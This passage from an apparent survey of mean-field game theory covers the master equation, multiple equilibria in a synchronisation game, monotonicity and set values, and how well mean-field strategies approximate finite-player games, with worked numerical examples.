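A path equilibrium requires one value for each date and state. In the master equation, the value also depends on m, which can take infinitely many values. A computer can store V on a grid. If, for example, every share is a multiple of 1%, the grid has 101 points for two states, 5,151 for three, about 4.6 million for five and about 4 × 10^12 for ten. Cohen and colleagues consider traditional methods workable only up to three states. If the state is a continuous quantity such as wealth, m has infinitely many dimensions. *A Measure-Consistent Operator Learning Method for Infinite-Dimensional Master Equations* (2026) notes that solving such equations directly remains much harder than solving for a single path.

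Going back to the exact n-player recursion does not help when n is large. According to Höfer, Laurière and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Schemes for Markov Perfect Equilibria*, the recursion has d(N+d−1)!/(N!(d−1)!) unknowns per date with N other players and d states. For 1,000 other players, this is 2,002 with two states but about 3 × 10^22 with ten. The paper's method guesses the others' rule, computes the tagged player's best response to it, and repeats. In the paper's continuous-time model with strongly concave payoffs, this converges to the equilibrium from any starting rule, without monotonicity, whereas repeated best response cycled in the discrete two-place game. Mixing each new rule with the previous one made the computation more stable. Each round still involves every distribution, so a second version uses neural networks trained on simulated play.

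Cohen and colleagues approximate the master equation with neural networks using two methods. The first uses a separate network for each date. It starts from the known terminal payoff and works backward, training each network against the one for the following date. The second trains a single network, with inputs t, s and m, to reduce the amount by which it violates the equation at randomly sampled points. For both methods, they prove that networks with arbitrarily small training error exist, and that any network with a small error is close to the true V at every distribution. These theorems assume monotone payoffs and define the error as the largest over all inputs, whereas in practice it can be checked only on a sample. The experiments go up to dimension 15, which is far too high for a grid.

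In many economic models, the distribution m affects payoffs only through a few prices. Moll and Ryzhik (2025), in *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations*, explain why replacing m with those prices doesn't simplify the master equation. Tomorrow's price depends on the whole of m, not just on today's price. For example, two industries with equal capacity have the same price today, but if all the machines in one of them are about to wear out, its price will soon be higher. Moll and Ryzhik show that the problem remains even if players make no decisions and only want to know the expected value of future payoffs.

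Some researchers consider it unrealistic that households and firms solve the equation nicknamed the "Monster equation". In their alternative, players use a simple rule to forecast tomorrow's price from today's price alone, and update the rule's parameters as they observe new prices. The value then depends on the player's own state, the price and any common shock, so an ordinary Bellman recursion is enough. The resulting strategies are optimal given the forecasts, but they form an equilibrium in the sense used here only if the forecasts are also correct, which a rule based on today's price alone generally cannot ensure.

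## Can the same game have several equilibrium values?

A game can have several equilibria from the same starting distribution, and a player in a given state can have a different value in each. This happens easily when players want to be where the others are. The master equation, however, assigns only one value to each date, state and distribution.

### A synchronisation game

Höfer and colleagues give an example with a single decision. Each player starts in state 0 or state 1 and chooses a probability a of switching. This choice lowers the player's payoff by a²/(2h), where h is the length of the time step. The terminal payoff is minus the share of players who end up in the other state.

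Let y be the share of players who end in state 1. Switching changes the terminal payoff of a player in state 0 from −y to −(1−y), a gain of 2y − 1. The player's best switching probability a maximises a(2y−1) − a²/(2h), so a = h(2y−1), or the nearest value in [0, 1] if this falls outside that range. A player in state 1 switches with probability h(1−2y), subject to the same limits.

Suppose half the players start in each state. If y is above 1/2, only players in state 0 switch, so y = ½ + ½ min(h(2y−1), 1). Writing d = 2y − 1 turns this into

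d = min(hd, 1).

For h = 2 the solutions are d = 0 and d = 1, and by symmetry d = −1 is an equilibrium too. The share in state 1 can therefore end at 0, 1/2 or 1:

| Final share in state 1 | Who switches | Value in state 0 | Value in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone in state 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | Nobody | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | Everyone in state 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

Starting most players in the same state does not remove the problem. With h = 2, everyone ending in state 0 is still an equilibrium even if 90% of the players start in state 1. Each of these players expects all the others to leave, so they would rather switch and lose 0.25 than stay alone and lose 1.

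If h is below 1, hd is smaller than d for every positive d, so only the even split is an equilibrium. At h = 1 the equation becomes d = d, so every final share from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium. (Höfer and colleagues also list only three equilibria for this case.) The value of a player in state 1 can then be any number from −0.625, at a final share of 1/4, to 0, at a final share of 1.

Independent noise can add equilibria. In the noisy version of the game, each player must switch with probability at least σ²h and at most 1 − σ²h. With σ² = 0.1 and h = 2, the limits are 0.2 and 0.8. If y is at least 1/2, players in state 1 switch with the minimum probability, so y = 0.4 + a/2, where a is the probability for players in state 0. There are three possibilities:

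- If a is at its minimum of 0.2, then y = 0.5.
- If a is between the limits, then a = 2(2y−1), which gives y = 0.6 and a = 0.4.
- If a is at its maximum of 0.8, then y = 0.8.

By symmetry, 0.2 and 0.4 are also equilibria, bringing the total to five. The values for a player who starts in state 0 are −0.33, −0.45, −0.51, −0.56 and −0.48, ordered from the lowest final share to the highest.

For this σ², the game has five equilibria when h is between about 1.15 and 4.35, three at each endpoint of that range, and one outside it. The equilibrium is unique again at large h because the permitted probabilities approach 1/2, leaving players almost no choice. If σ² exceeds 3 − 2√2 (about 0.17), the even split is the only equilibrium at every h.

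### Short steps and short horizons

Short steps make switching expensive, which can turn the best response into a contraction (see the previous section). Höfer and colleagues prove that a one-step game therefore has exactly one equilibrium from each starting distribution if

h < γ/L.

Here γ measures how concave the stage payoff is in the switching rates, and L is the number of reachable states times the maximum rate at which the next value changes with the distribution. If the other players change their switching probabilities by some amount, the next distribution changes by at most that amount. Each player's best response then changes by at most hL/(2γ) times that amount, and under the condition this factor is below 1/2.

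In the synchronisation game, γ = 1/4 and L = 1, so the theorem guarantees uniqueness for h below 1/4. The actual limit is 1, four times as large, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

With several steps, the condition must hold at each date, and the bound on L grows with each step backward. If the crowd matters only at the end, as it does here, the bound after k steps satisfies

1/L_k = 1/L_0 − kh/γ.

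It stays finite only while the total time kh is below γ/L_0, which is 1/4 in this game. Dividing the same period into shorter steps does not raise this limit.

This is more than a weakness of the proof. Let the synchronisation game last for a total time T, divided into very many tiny steps, and start again from an even split without noise. If w is the advantage of being in state 1, players in state 0 switch at rate w, and w grows at rate w²/2 until it reaches d at the end. Solving for the final distribution gives

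d = 1 − (1 + dT/2)^{−2}.

For small d, the right-hand side is about Td, and the equation has a positive solution exactly when T is greater than 1. When T = 2, the positive solution is d ≈ 0.62, so the share in state 1 can end at 0.19, 0.5 or 0.81.

Averboukh and Mayorga (2026), in *Mean field game value multifunction*, find a similar trade-off for players who move around a circle in continuous time, each with independent noise. A single terminal payoff produces at least two equilibria for every starting time more than ε before the end, but the equilibrium is unique for starting times close enough to the end. As ε shrinks, the payoff's dependence on the distribution must grow in proportion to 1/ε, and no payoff of the type they consider can produce this result with a lower order of growth.

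Höfer and colleagues prove that, for any finite number n of players and any horizon, the symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium is unique if the steps are short enough. The payoffs need only depend continuously on the distribution. However, the step length that their proof requires shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the result does not carry over to a continuum of players.

With longer steps, even a two-player game can have several equilibria. Suppose two players start apart in the synchronisation game with h = 2. If both switch, they remain apart. In one equilibrium, the player in state 1 switches and the player in state 0 stays. In another, they do the reverse. In a third, each player switches with probability 0.4.

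### Lasry–Lions monotonicity

Monotonicity gives uniqueness for any step length and any horizon. Suppose the transition law does not depend on the aggregate, and the stage payoff splits into two parts, r(s,a,m) = r₀(s,a) + f(s,m). The Lasry–Lions condition is that

Σ_s [f(s,m) − f(s,m′)] · [m(s) − m′(s)] ≤ 0 for all distributions m and m′,

and that the same holds for g. Roughly, when players move from some states to others, the states that gain players become less attractive relative to those that lose them. The condition is strict if equality holds only when m = m′.

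The proof of uniqueness compares two equilibria, (π, m) and (π′, m′), with the same initial distribution. Each strategy is optimal against its own path, so J(π;m) ≥ J(π′;m) and J(π′;m′) ≥ J(π;m′). Adding these inequalities and rearranging gives

0 ≤ [J(π;m) − J(π;m′)] − [J(π′;m) − J(π′;m′)].

A player who uses π is in state s at time t with probability m_t(s), whichever path the others follow, because q does not depend on the aggregate. The payoffs r₀ therefore cancel within each bracket. The first bracket becomes the sum over t and s of m_t(s)[f(s,m_t) − f(s,m′_t)], with g in place of f at time T. The second is the same sum weighted by m′_t(s). Their difference is

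Σ_t Σ_s [f(s,m_t) − f(s,m′_t)] · [m_t(s) − m′_t(s)],

which cannot be positive under the condition. It must therefore be zero, and if the condition is strict, the two paths coincide at every date. The Bellman recursion then gives the same values in both equilibria.

For the congestion payoff f(s,m) = −m(s), the sum in the condition is −Σ_s [m(s) − m′(s)]², which is negative unless m = m′. The two-place game with 80% of players starting in A therefore has only one equilibrium path, 0.8, 0.55, 0.55. (Repeated best response still cycles in that game, so a unique equilibrium need not be easy to find.)

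The same argument also applies to the joint distribution of states and actions. In the Cournot model, where a firm earns a·p(ā) before costs, the sum becomes (ā − ā′)(p(ā) − p(ā′)). This is never positive if the price falls as output rises.

The synchronisation game reverses the sign, so the sum is +Σ_s [m(s) − m′(s)]², but the game still has a unique equilibrium for h below 1. Monotonicity is therefore not necessary for uniqueness. Some congestion models also violate the assumptions. If a crowd slows players down through q, the state probabilities of a player who uses π are no longer m_t(s) against every path, and the proof fails.

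If the condition holds but is not strict, the argument shows only that each strategy is also optimal against the other path. This still proves that the equilibrium is unique if best responses are unique. Otherwise, the game may have several equilibrium values. *Set Values for Mean Field Games* (Iseri and Zhang, 2021) gives an example. Each player starts in one of two states with equal probability, then chooses a probability a, say between 0.1 and 0.9, of landing in the first state, and loses a(1−a). At the end, every player also loses an amount equal to the share of players in the first state, whatever their own state.

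The sum in the condition is zero here because the final loss is the same in both states. A single player cannot influence that loss, so each player only minimises a(1−a), for which 0.1 and 0.9 are equally good. Each player's value is −0.19 if everyone chooses 0.1, −0.99 if everyone chooses 0.9, and −0.59 if players in one state choose 0.1 and those in the other choose 0.9.

### A recursion for sets of values

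When uniqueness fails, one can keep all the equilibrium values. For each date t and distribution m, let 𝕍_t(m) be the set of value functions V_t(·) from all equilibria that start there. Iseri and Zhang call this the raw set value. In the synchronisation game with h = 2, no noise and an even start, it has three elements, with state 0 listed first:

(0, −0.25), (−0.5, −0.5) and (−0.25, 0).

Each element of the set gives a value for every state because all players take part in the same equilibrium. The pair (0, 0) is not in the set, although each state has the value 0 in some equilibrium.

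These sets satisfy a recursion of their own. A function V belongs to 𝕍_t(m) exactly when there are action probabilities π_t and a function W such that

V(s) = max_a [ r(s,a,m) + Σ_{s′} q(s′|s,a,m) W(s′) ] for every s,

π_t uses only maximising actions, and W belongs to 𝕍_{t+1}(m′), where m′ is the distribution that π_t produces from m. Iseri and Zhang prove this for finitely many states, and for any later date in place of t+1.

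One half of the proof joins two equilibria. If W comes from an equilibrium that starts at m′, and π_t is optimal given W, then no player can gain by deviating before or after the join. The other half splits an equilibrium in two, and the later part must be optimal in every state. To ensure this, Iseri and Zhang assume that every transition has positive probability. Otherwise an equilibrium strategy might be suboptimal in states that no player reaches.

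The recursion requires a choice of continuation value only at the distribution that players actually reach, whereas the master equation requires one at every distribution. In the earlier example, where players first choose between A and B and then between L and R, a bad choice of continuations at time 1 left no equilibrium at time 0. The set 𝕍_1 contains the values of both continuations at every distribution, so it still includes the value that supports "everyone moves to B and then picks L".

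*Dynamic Set Values for Nonzero Sum Games with Multiple Equilibriums* had already established such a recursion for finitely many players, with strategies that may depend on the whole history. Iseri and Zhang note that the recursion generally fails in those games if strategies depend only on the current state. Players may need different continuations after two histories that later lead to the same state, and they would then have to remember which continuation they were following. In a mean-field game the distribution follows one path, so players have only one continuation.

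The permitted strategies still affect which values the set contains. In the example with values −0.19, −0.59 and −0.99, suppose 30% of the players began in the first state, before the chance move. If those players choose 0.1 and the rest choose 0.9, everyone's value is −0.75. This fourth value requires players to remember where they began. If players may randomise, every value from −0.99 to −0.19 is possible, and remembering where they began adds no further values. Iseri and Zhang prove in general that own-state and history-dependent mixed strategies give the same raw set value.

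### Exact and approximate equilibria

The raw set value can change abruptly. In the synchronisation game, it contains one element at h = 0.999 and infinitely many at h = 1. Yet at h = 0.999, a strategy that sends everyone to state 1 is almost an equilibrium. A player in state 0 could do better by switching with probability 0.999 instead of 1, but would gain only 0.0000005.

Iseri and Zhang therefore define the set value through ε-equilibria. A function belongs to the set value if, for every ε > 0, some ε-equilibrium has payoffs within ε of that function. This extends the supremum used in the one-player problem. In the earlier example, where a player chooses a number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives it, the raw set value is empty but the set value is {1}.

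The set value satisfies a similar recursion, with errors that shrink to zero. It is also the limit of the corresponding sets for n players who all use the same strategy, if n goes to infinity with ε fixed and ε then goes to zero. If players in the same state may use different strategies, the limit is the set value for mixed strategies.

Averboukh and Mayorga work with exact equilibria instead, which is possible because, in their continuous-time model, a limit of equilibrium values is again an equilibrium value. Their central object is a value multifunction, which assigns to each starting time and distribution a set of value functions, each of which must come from an equilibrium that starts there. A value multifunction may leave out some of the equilibrium value functions, but the largest one includes them all and corresponds to the raw set value.

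Their main theorem also runs in the opposite direction. Iseri and Zhang start from the set of all equilibrium values and prove that it satisfies a recursion. Averboukh and Mayorga start from any proposed collection of sets and give conditions which ensure that every function in it is an equilibrium value:

- At time T, the set for each distribution m contains only the terminal payoff g(·,m).
- From any listed value, equilibrium play over a time interval leads to a distribution and a continuation value that are also listed.
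- The collection is closed, so it contains the limits of its own elements.

The argument builds a chain of listed values. Starting from one, equilibrium play over a short interval leads to another, and so on toward T. The second condition covers only intervals that end before T, so it does not by itself tie the chain to the terminal payoff. Closedness does, because the limit of the chain must be listed at T, where g is the only entry. The second condition need only be checked on intervals shorter than some fixed length. In discrete time, the last step reaches T directly, so closedness is not needed to tie the chain to the terminal payoff.

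### Settling on one equilibrium

Players cannot tell from a set of values which equilibrium to expect. Iseri and Zhang leave choosing a best value to future research, but they remark that finding a single equilibrium is unsatisfactory, especially if it is not Pareto optimal. Pareto optimality rules out the even split in the synchronisation game with h = 2, since everyone is better off in either of the other two equilibria. Neither of those two is better for everyone than the other, because players in each state prefer that the others come to them.

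Choosing the equilibrium with the higher average payoff usually selects just one. If a share p of players starts in state 1, the average payoff is −(1−p)/4 when everyone ends in state 1 and −p/4 when everyone ends in state 0, so it is higher when the majority stays where it is. The averages are equal at p = 1/2, and the value of a player in state 0 drops from 0 to −0.25 as p rises past that point. Such a selection rule therefore makes the value function jump, which can cause problems at earlier dates.

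Players can also coordinate through a shared forecast. With h = 2 and an even start, suppose everyone expects a final share of 0.51 in state 1, then repeatedly replaces the forecast with the share that results when everyone best responds to it. The forecast rises to 0.52, 0.54, 0.58, 0.66, 0.82 and finally 1. The even split is unstable because any small error in the forecast doubles in each round. But with noise of σ² = 0.1, forecasts between 0.4 and 0.6 lead back to 0.5, and only those above 0.6 lead to 0.8. The players may then settle on the even split, although a share of either 0.2 or 0.8 would give everyone a higher payoff.

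Players who all see the same coin toss could agree to meet in state 0 after heads and state 1 after tails. Nobody would gain by ignoring the coin, since both outcomes are equilibria, and each player would get −0.125 on average. The pair (−0.125, −0.125) is not in the set value above, because the strategies considered there cannot depend on a public signal.

Iseri and Zhang mention existing approaches to multiple equilibria, such as considering only a special type of equilibrium or adding enough noise to make the equilibrium unique. This noise must be common to the whole population, because independent noise averages out in a continuum of players. In the synchronisation game, independent noise raised the number of equilibria from three to five. Once the equilibrium is unique, one can reduce the common noise and see which of the original equilibria the solution approaches.

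Individual moves in a large but finite population do not average out completely, so the population has some common randomness of its own. When the time steps are short enough, the n-player synchronisation game has a unique symmetric equilibrium. Swapping the labels of the two states leaves the game unchanged, so this equilibrium must treat them alike. If the players start exactly evenly split between the states and then gather in one, chance determines which.

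## How well do these strategies perform with finitely many players?

In the continuum game, a player's action affects only that player's own payoff and next state. With n players, it also shifts the aggregate by about 1/n. The action therefore enters the supremum both directly and through the aggregate, and a strategy computed for the continuum omits the second effect.

### A player's own effect on the aggregate

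In the Cournot model, the neglected effect is market power. Suppose n firms have no production costs and face the price 1 − ā, where ā is average output. A firm that ignored its own effect on ā would expand as long as the price was positive, so in the continuum the equilibrium price is zero. With n firms, an extra unit of one firm's output lowers the price by 1/n on everything it sells. If the firm produces a, its payoff a(1 − ā) is highest when 1 − ā = a/n. If all firms choose the same quantity, a = n/(n+1) and the price is 1/(n+1), which is 0.2 with four firms and 0.01 with 99.

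The same effect appears in the two-place game with T = 2, a moving cost of 0.2 and 80% of the players starting in A. Suppose for now that players fix their plans at time 0 and cannot react to one another. Let k be the number of other players who will be in A at times 1 and 2. A player in A who stays loses 2(k+1)/n over these two periods. One who moves joins n − 1 − k others in B and loses 0.2 + 2(n−k)/n. Moving is better if

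k/n > 0.55 − 0.5/n.

In the continuum the threshold is 0.55. (The ratio k/n counts the others in A as a fraction of all n players. As a fraction of the other n − 1, the threshold is 0.55 + 0.05/(n−1), so even the sign of the correction depends on the way of counting.)

With n = 10, eight players start in A. Each of them prefers to leave if more than five others will be in A, prefers to stay if fewer than five will be, and is indifferent at exactly five. A pure equilibrium leaves five or six players in A. If six stay, each of them has five others in A and is indifferent, while the two who left would have had six and prefer having left. If five stay, each has four others in A and prefers to stay, while the three who left would have had five and are indifferent. If seven stay, each of them would rather have left, and if four stay, each player who left would rather have stayed. The equilibrium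 is not symmetric, because players who start in the same place act differently.

In a symmetric equilibrium, every player in A moves with the same probability p. Payoffs are linear in k, so only its expected value matters, and indifference requires

(0.8n − 1)(1 − p) = 0.55n − 0.5, or p = (0.25n − 0.5)/(0.8n − 1).

If everyone instead uses the mean-field probability 0.3125, a player who stays expects a share of 0.55 + 0.3125/n in A, and a player who moves expects 0.45 + 0.6875/n in B. Over two periods, staying is better by 0.75/n. The mean-field strategy moves with probability 0.3125, so a player who switches to always staying gains about 0.234/n.

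| Players | Exact symmetric p | Gain from deviating if all use 0.3125 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.286 | 0.0234 |
| 100 | 0.310 | 0.0023 |
| 1,000 | 0.3123 | 0.0002 |

The mean-field strategy is thus an ε-equilibrium of the n-player game with fixed plans, with ε = 0.234/n.

### The approximation theorem

Saldi and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for discounted games without a last period. The n players draw their initial states independently from m_0, and all use the strategy π of a mean-field equilibrium. For every ε > 0 there is a number n(ε) such that their strategies form an ε-equilibrium whenever n ≥ n(ε).

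The theorem also requires assumptions beyond those that guarantee a mean-field equilibrium. A small change in the aggregate must have a small effect on r and q, uniformly over all states and actions, and for q this is stronger than weak continuity. Suppose a car's next position is its present position plus the average speed of traffic. A slight change in the average then moves all the probability to a different point, which violates the condition. In an example, Saldi and colleagues satisfy the condition by adding normally distributed noise to each player's movement.

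The equilibrium strategy must also vary continuously with the player's own state. If it jumped at some state, two populations with nearly the same distribution could behave very differently. This condition is hard to check in general, but it holds in the paper's example if the bracketed expression in the recursion always has a unique maximiser. With finitely many states and actions, it holds automatically, and the first condition holds if r and q are continuous in the aggregate.

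The first step of the proof is to show that if everyone uses π, the empirical distribution at each date approaches m_t as n grows. At time 0 this follows from the law of large numbers. At any later date t+1, the empirical distribution can differ from m_{t+1} for two reasons. First, the players' transitions are random. They are independent given the states at time t, so the random error in each state's share of players has variance of order 1/n. Second, the players start from the empirical distribution at time t instead of m_t. That difference is small by induction, and its effect is small by continuity.

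Next, one player deviates to a strategy π′, which may be a different one for each n. The deviator makes up only 1/n of the population, and the others' strategies don't respond to the aggregate, so the distribution still approaches m_t. The deviator's payoff therefore approaches what π′ would earn against the fixed path. Writing R_n for payoffs in the n-player game, we get

R_n(π′;π) ≈ J(π′;m) ≤ J(π;m) ≈ R_n(π;π).

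The middle inequality holds because π is optimal against m. Discounting makes the payoffs after a distant date negligible, so the two approximations need to be accurate at only finitely many dates.

The theorem does not give a formula for n(ε), and it covers only deviations that depend on time and the player's own state. A player who can see the aggregate may gain more. In the two-place game, moving late is worthwhile if, by chance, the other players in A at time 1 make up more than a fraction 0.6 − 0.5/n of all players. With 100 players, the option to move late is worth about 0.004 to a player who stayed at time 0, more than the 0.0023 in the table. With 1,000 players it is worth less than a millionth, because the share in A is almost never that far from 0.55.

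Saldi and colleagues add that the result holds with a finite horizon, and for a game that begins at a later date t if the players' states are then independent draws from m_t. It does not cover play after an unexpected event leaves the distribution of states far from m_t. For example, if a blocked road leaves 70% of the players in A at time 1 and everyone follows the original plan of staying, a player who leaves A gains about 0.2, no matter how many players there are.

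### How quickly the error shrinks

The random error in each share is typically of order 1/√n, which is much larger than one player's own effect of 1/n. Many proofs bound the gain from deviating by the size of this error and therefore obtain an ε of order 1/√n. Making ε a hundred times smaller requires a hundred times as many players if ε is proportional to 1/n, but ten thousand times as many if it is proportional to 1/√n.

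Huang and Yang (2021), in *Linear Quadratic Mean Field Games*, prove the faster rate, 1/n, for continuous-time games in which states respond linearly to actions and averages, and payoffs are quadratic. They obtain explicit formulas for a player's payoff when everyone uses the mean-field strategy and when that player alone switches to an exact best response. The two payoffs differ by order 1/n. They attribute the usual 1/√n rate to the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which earlier proofs used to estimate payoffs. The only earlier 1/n result they know of is by Basna, Hilbert and Kolokoltsov, for a game with finitely many states.

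Quadratic payoffs make the faster rate plausible. On average, a mean-zero random error of order 1/√n has no effect on a linear term and adds only order 1/n to a squared term. The two-place game with fixed plans is linear in the shares, so the random errors average to zero and only the player's own effect remains.

Payoffs with a kink can make the slower rate unavoidable. Suppose each player independently starts in A or B with probability 1/2 and may accept a bet that lowers their payoff by |m_0(A) − 1/2|. In the continuum, the share of players in A is exactly 1/2, so the bet causes no loss and "always accept" is an equilibrium strategy. With n players, the average loss is about 0.4/√n, or 0.04 when n = 100, and any player can avoid it by refusing the bet.

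(A later section discusses an approximation that relies on the players choosing similar actions.)

### Do exact equilibria converge?

The results so far describe how a mean-field equilibrium strategy performs with n players. They do not show whether exact equilibria of the n-player games approach a mean-field equilibrium as n grows, because an ε-equilibrium need not be close to an exact one, as the synchronisation game with h = 0.999 showed.

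Höfer and colleagues prove convergence when the time step and horizon are short enough for them to solve the master equation. These limits do not depend on n. Within them, the n-player game and the continuum game each have a unique symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium. As n grows, the n-player values and strategies converge to those of the continuum game, uniformly over all dates, states and distributions. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

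The proof uses a bound, valid for every n, on how fast the values and strategies can change with the distribution. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, functions with such a common bound have a subsequence that converges uniformly. By the law of large numbers, the random next distribution in the n-player recursion approaches the deterministic one as n grows, so the limit of the subsequence solves the master equation. Since the master equation has only one solution, all convergent subsequences have the same limit, and the entire sequence converges to it.

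In the synchronisation game with a single step of length h = 0.2, the switching probability approaches its continuum value as the number of players grows. Suppose 70% of the players start in state 1. They all stay, and players in state 0 switch with probability a = 0.2(2y − 1), where y is the share of the *other* players they expect to end in state 1. In the continuum, this gives a = 0.0909. With ten players, a player in state 0 sees seven of the nine others in state 1, which is 78% instead of 70%, and switches with probability 0.122. With 100 players the probability is 0.0938, and with 1,000 it is 0.0912.

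### Cooperation through punishment

Without such conditions, convergence can fail even when the mean-field equilibrium is unique. Doncel and colleagues show this with a continuous-time version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player is in state C (cooperate) or D (defect) and can choose a new state at random times, on average once per unit of time. Let m(C) and m(D) be the fractions of players in each state. Per unit of time, a player in C loses m(C) + 3m(D), and a player in D loses 2m(D). A player in D therefore loses m(C) + m(D) = 1 less than a player in C, whatever the others do. With a continuum of players, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose D at every opportunity.

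If n players all start in C and follow the rule "choose C if everyone is in C, and D otherwise", each player loses 1 per unit of time forever. Losses at time t are multiplied by e^{−βt}, where β is the discount rate, so each player's total discounted loss is 1/β.

A player who switches to D causes all the others to choose D at their next opportunity. When n is large, the share in D grows approximately as 1 − e^{−t}, so the deviator loses at least

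∫ 2(1 − e^{−t}) e^{−βt} dt = 2/β − 2/(β+1) = 2/(β(β+1)), where the integral runs from 0 to ∞.

This exceeds 1/β whenever β < 1. For example, when β = 0.5, cooperation costs 2 and defection costs at least 2.67. The rule is therefore an equilibrium from this starting point when β < 1 and n is large, and the players' values do not converge to those of the continuum game.

However, the rule is not a Markov perfect equilibrium. If the only player in D is the next to choose, returning to C would restore cooperation, but the rule prescribes D. This flaw disappears if each player instead chooses C when all the *other* players are in C, and D otherwise. A lone defector who is the next to choose then returns to C. If someone else is in D, choosing C would lower the player's payoff by about 1 per unit of time until their next opportunity to choose, and the chance of restoring cooperation would be at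 most of order 1/n. For β < 1 and n large enough, the modified rule is optimal from every state. Requiring players to act optimally after every deviation therefore does not eliminate the problem.

This does not contradict the theorem of Höfer and colleagues. Under their conditions, when one player changes state and so shifts the aggregate by 1/n, each of the others adjusts the probability of moving by at most a constant times 1/n. Under the punishment rules, the same shift makes everyone switch from C to D.

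### Punishment before a known end

In a finite-horizon game with only C and D, cooperation unravels. No punishment can follow the last choice, so players choose D. They then have no reason to cooperate at the choice before it, and so on back to the start. Doncel and colleagues restore cooperation by adding a third state, P (punish). The table shows what a player loses per unit of time if everyone else is in the same state. When the others are spread over several states, the loss is the corresponding average.

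| Own state | Others in C | Others in D | Others in P |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| P | 0 | 3 | 3 |

D is the best reply to D, and P is the best reply to P, so the players can end the game in either state, but P is worse for all of them. They choose C before time 1 as long as everyone is in C, and D from time 1 onward as long as nobody is in P. In all other cases they choose P. A player who defects early therefore faces a population in P instead of D for the rest of the game, which makes that player worse off by 1 per unit of time. If the horizon is long enough, this loss outweighs the gain from defecting.

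A player who defects just before time 1 escapes punishment if nobody else gets to choose in the time left. With n players, the wait for the next choice is only about 1/n, so few players ever have this opportunity, and the expected gain from planning to use it is of order 1/n. The rule is therefore only an ε-equilibrium, with an ε that vanishes as n grows.

Cooperation is impossible in the continuum, where D is better than C unless everyone is already in P. Doncel and colleagues list two equilibria of that game, one in which everyone always chooses D and one in which everyone always chooses P. There is also a third, in which each player picks D or P with equal probability. Of the three, players do best when everyone always chooses D. If everyone starts in C and the horizon is long, the n-player rule still saves each player about 1 in total compared with choosing D from the start.

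### Repeated games

In discrete time, all players can react to a deviation in the next round. Doncel and colleagues consider a repeated game in which a player who cooperates (C) earns 2m(C) and one who defects (D) earns 3m(C) + m(D). Everyone earns 2 if all choose C and 1 if all choose D. The players choose D for the first k rounds and C from then on, but if anyone departs from this pattern, they all choose D forever. Each player's total payoff, discounted by δ per round and multiplied by 1 − δ, is 1 + δ^k.

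A player who defects in a cooperative round earns 3 − 2/n once and 1 in every later round. This is no better than cooperating if

2 ≥ (1−δ)(3 − 2/n) + δ, or δ ≥ (n−2)/(2(n−1)).

The right-hand side is below 1/2 for every n, so players with δ = 1/2 can sustain cooperation in a group of any finite size. Each choice of k gives a different equilibrium value. This is an instance of the folk theorem, by which sufficiently patient players can obtain a wide range of equilibrium payoffs. In the continuum, a player who always defects gets 1 + 2δ^k because nobody reacts, so the pattern is not an equilibrium for any k.

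These equilibria depend on players detecting a single defection, however large the group. If each player chooses D by mistake with probability 1% in any round, ten players get through a round without a mistake about 90% of the time, but 1,000 players do so only about 0.004% of the time. A large group would therefore begin punishing almost immediately. Doncel and colleagues note that economists had already found "anti-folk theorems" for large repeated games, and expect mean-field equilibria to be the only possible limits in many other games, for example when players have incomplete information.

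### Strategies that cannot punish

Doncel and colleagues prove that convergence holds if strategies depend only on time and the player's own state. Suppose that, for each n, π_n is a symmetric ε_n-equilibrium among strategies of this kind, with ε_n going to zero. Then every subsequence of (π_n) contains a further subsequence that converges to a mean-field equilibrium strategy. In a game with several equilibria, different subsequences may converge to different ones.

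Their theorem is for continuous time, but the argument is simpler in discrete time with a finite horizon and finitely many states and actions. A strategy is then a finite list of probabilities π_t(a|s), so some subsequence of (π_n) converges to a strategy π. By assumption,

R_n(π_n;π_n) ≥ R_n(π′;π_n) − ε_n for every permitted π′.

The other players cannot respond to a deviation, so the deviator affects them only by shifting the aggregate in r and q by about 1/n. If r and q are continuous, R_n(π′;π) approaches J(π′;m^π) uniformly over all pairs of strategies. Since J is also continuous in the strategies, taking the limit on both sides gives J(π;m^π) ≥ J(π′;m^π), which is the condition for a mean-field equilibrium.

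The link between R_n and J does not hold under the punishment rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who switches to D while everyone else follows the original rule loses at least about 2/(β(β+1)) for every large n. In the continuum, the same player would lose nothing after the switch, because the others would keep cooperating.

In the two-place game, fixed plans already rule out such reactions, so the exact symmetric probabilities of moving (0.286, 0.310 and 0.3123) approach the mean-field value of 0.3125.

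## What does adding up the minor players' values show?

A road authority deciding whether to open a bridge needs to know the total value of the resulting traffic game to drivers. Tembine calculates this kind of total by adding up the minor players' Bellman recursions. In the same paper, Tembine also approximates the group's payoff when players choose similar actions, and this approximation can work with as few as two players.

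### The designer's decision

Tembine's designer, as described earlier, makes a single yes-or-no decision. If there is no game, the designer receives a fixed amount c. If there is one, the designer's payoff is r_g in each period, and r_g depends on what the minor players do. The designer therefore only has to compare c with the expected total of r_g. (The next section covers major players who keep acting.)

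To calculate that total, the designer must predict how the minor players will behave. Each of them follows the Bellman recursion, and if there are few players, each player's value also depends on the other players' states.

### Adding the recursions

Suppose the players are in equilibrium, and let a_j* be an action that attains the supremum in player j's recursion. Substituting it gives

V_{j,t}(s_j) = r(s_j,a_j*,m_t) + E V_{j,t+1}(s_j′).

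Now add these equations over all the players. If V_t is the sum of their values and r_g is the sum of their stage payoffs, the result is

V_t = r_g + E V_{t+1}.

The supremum has disappeared because each player has already maximised. The remaining equation is an accounting identity that would hold for any strategies if V_{j,t} stood for the payoff from following them. The designer can use it to calculate what an equilibrium is worth, but it does not help to find the equilibrium or show that the total is as high as possible.

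The two-player version of the two-place game illustrates this. Each player loses 1 in every period that both spend in the same place and loses 0.2 for each move. If they start together, there is an equilibrium in which each moves with probability 0.4375 at time 0 and has a value of −1.9, so their values add up to −3.8. The identity gives the same sum. The expected stage payoffs at time 0 add up to −2 − 2·0.4375·0.2 = −2.175. The players are together again at time 1 with probability 0.508, and their values then add up to −3.2, which contributes −1.625.

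Yet the game also has an asymmetric equilibrium, in which one player moves for certain and the other stays, and its total is only −2.2. A designer who would receive −3 without the game should propose the game if the players will coordinate on this equilibrium, but not if they will randomise.

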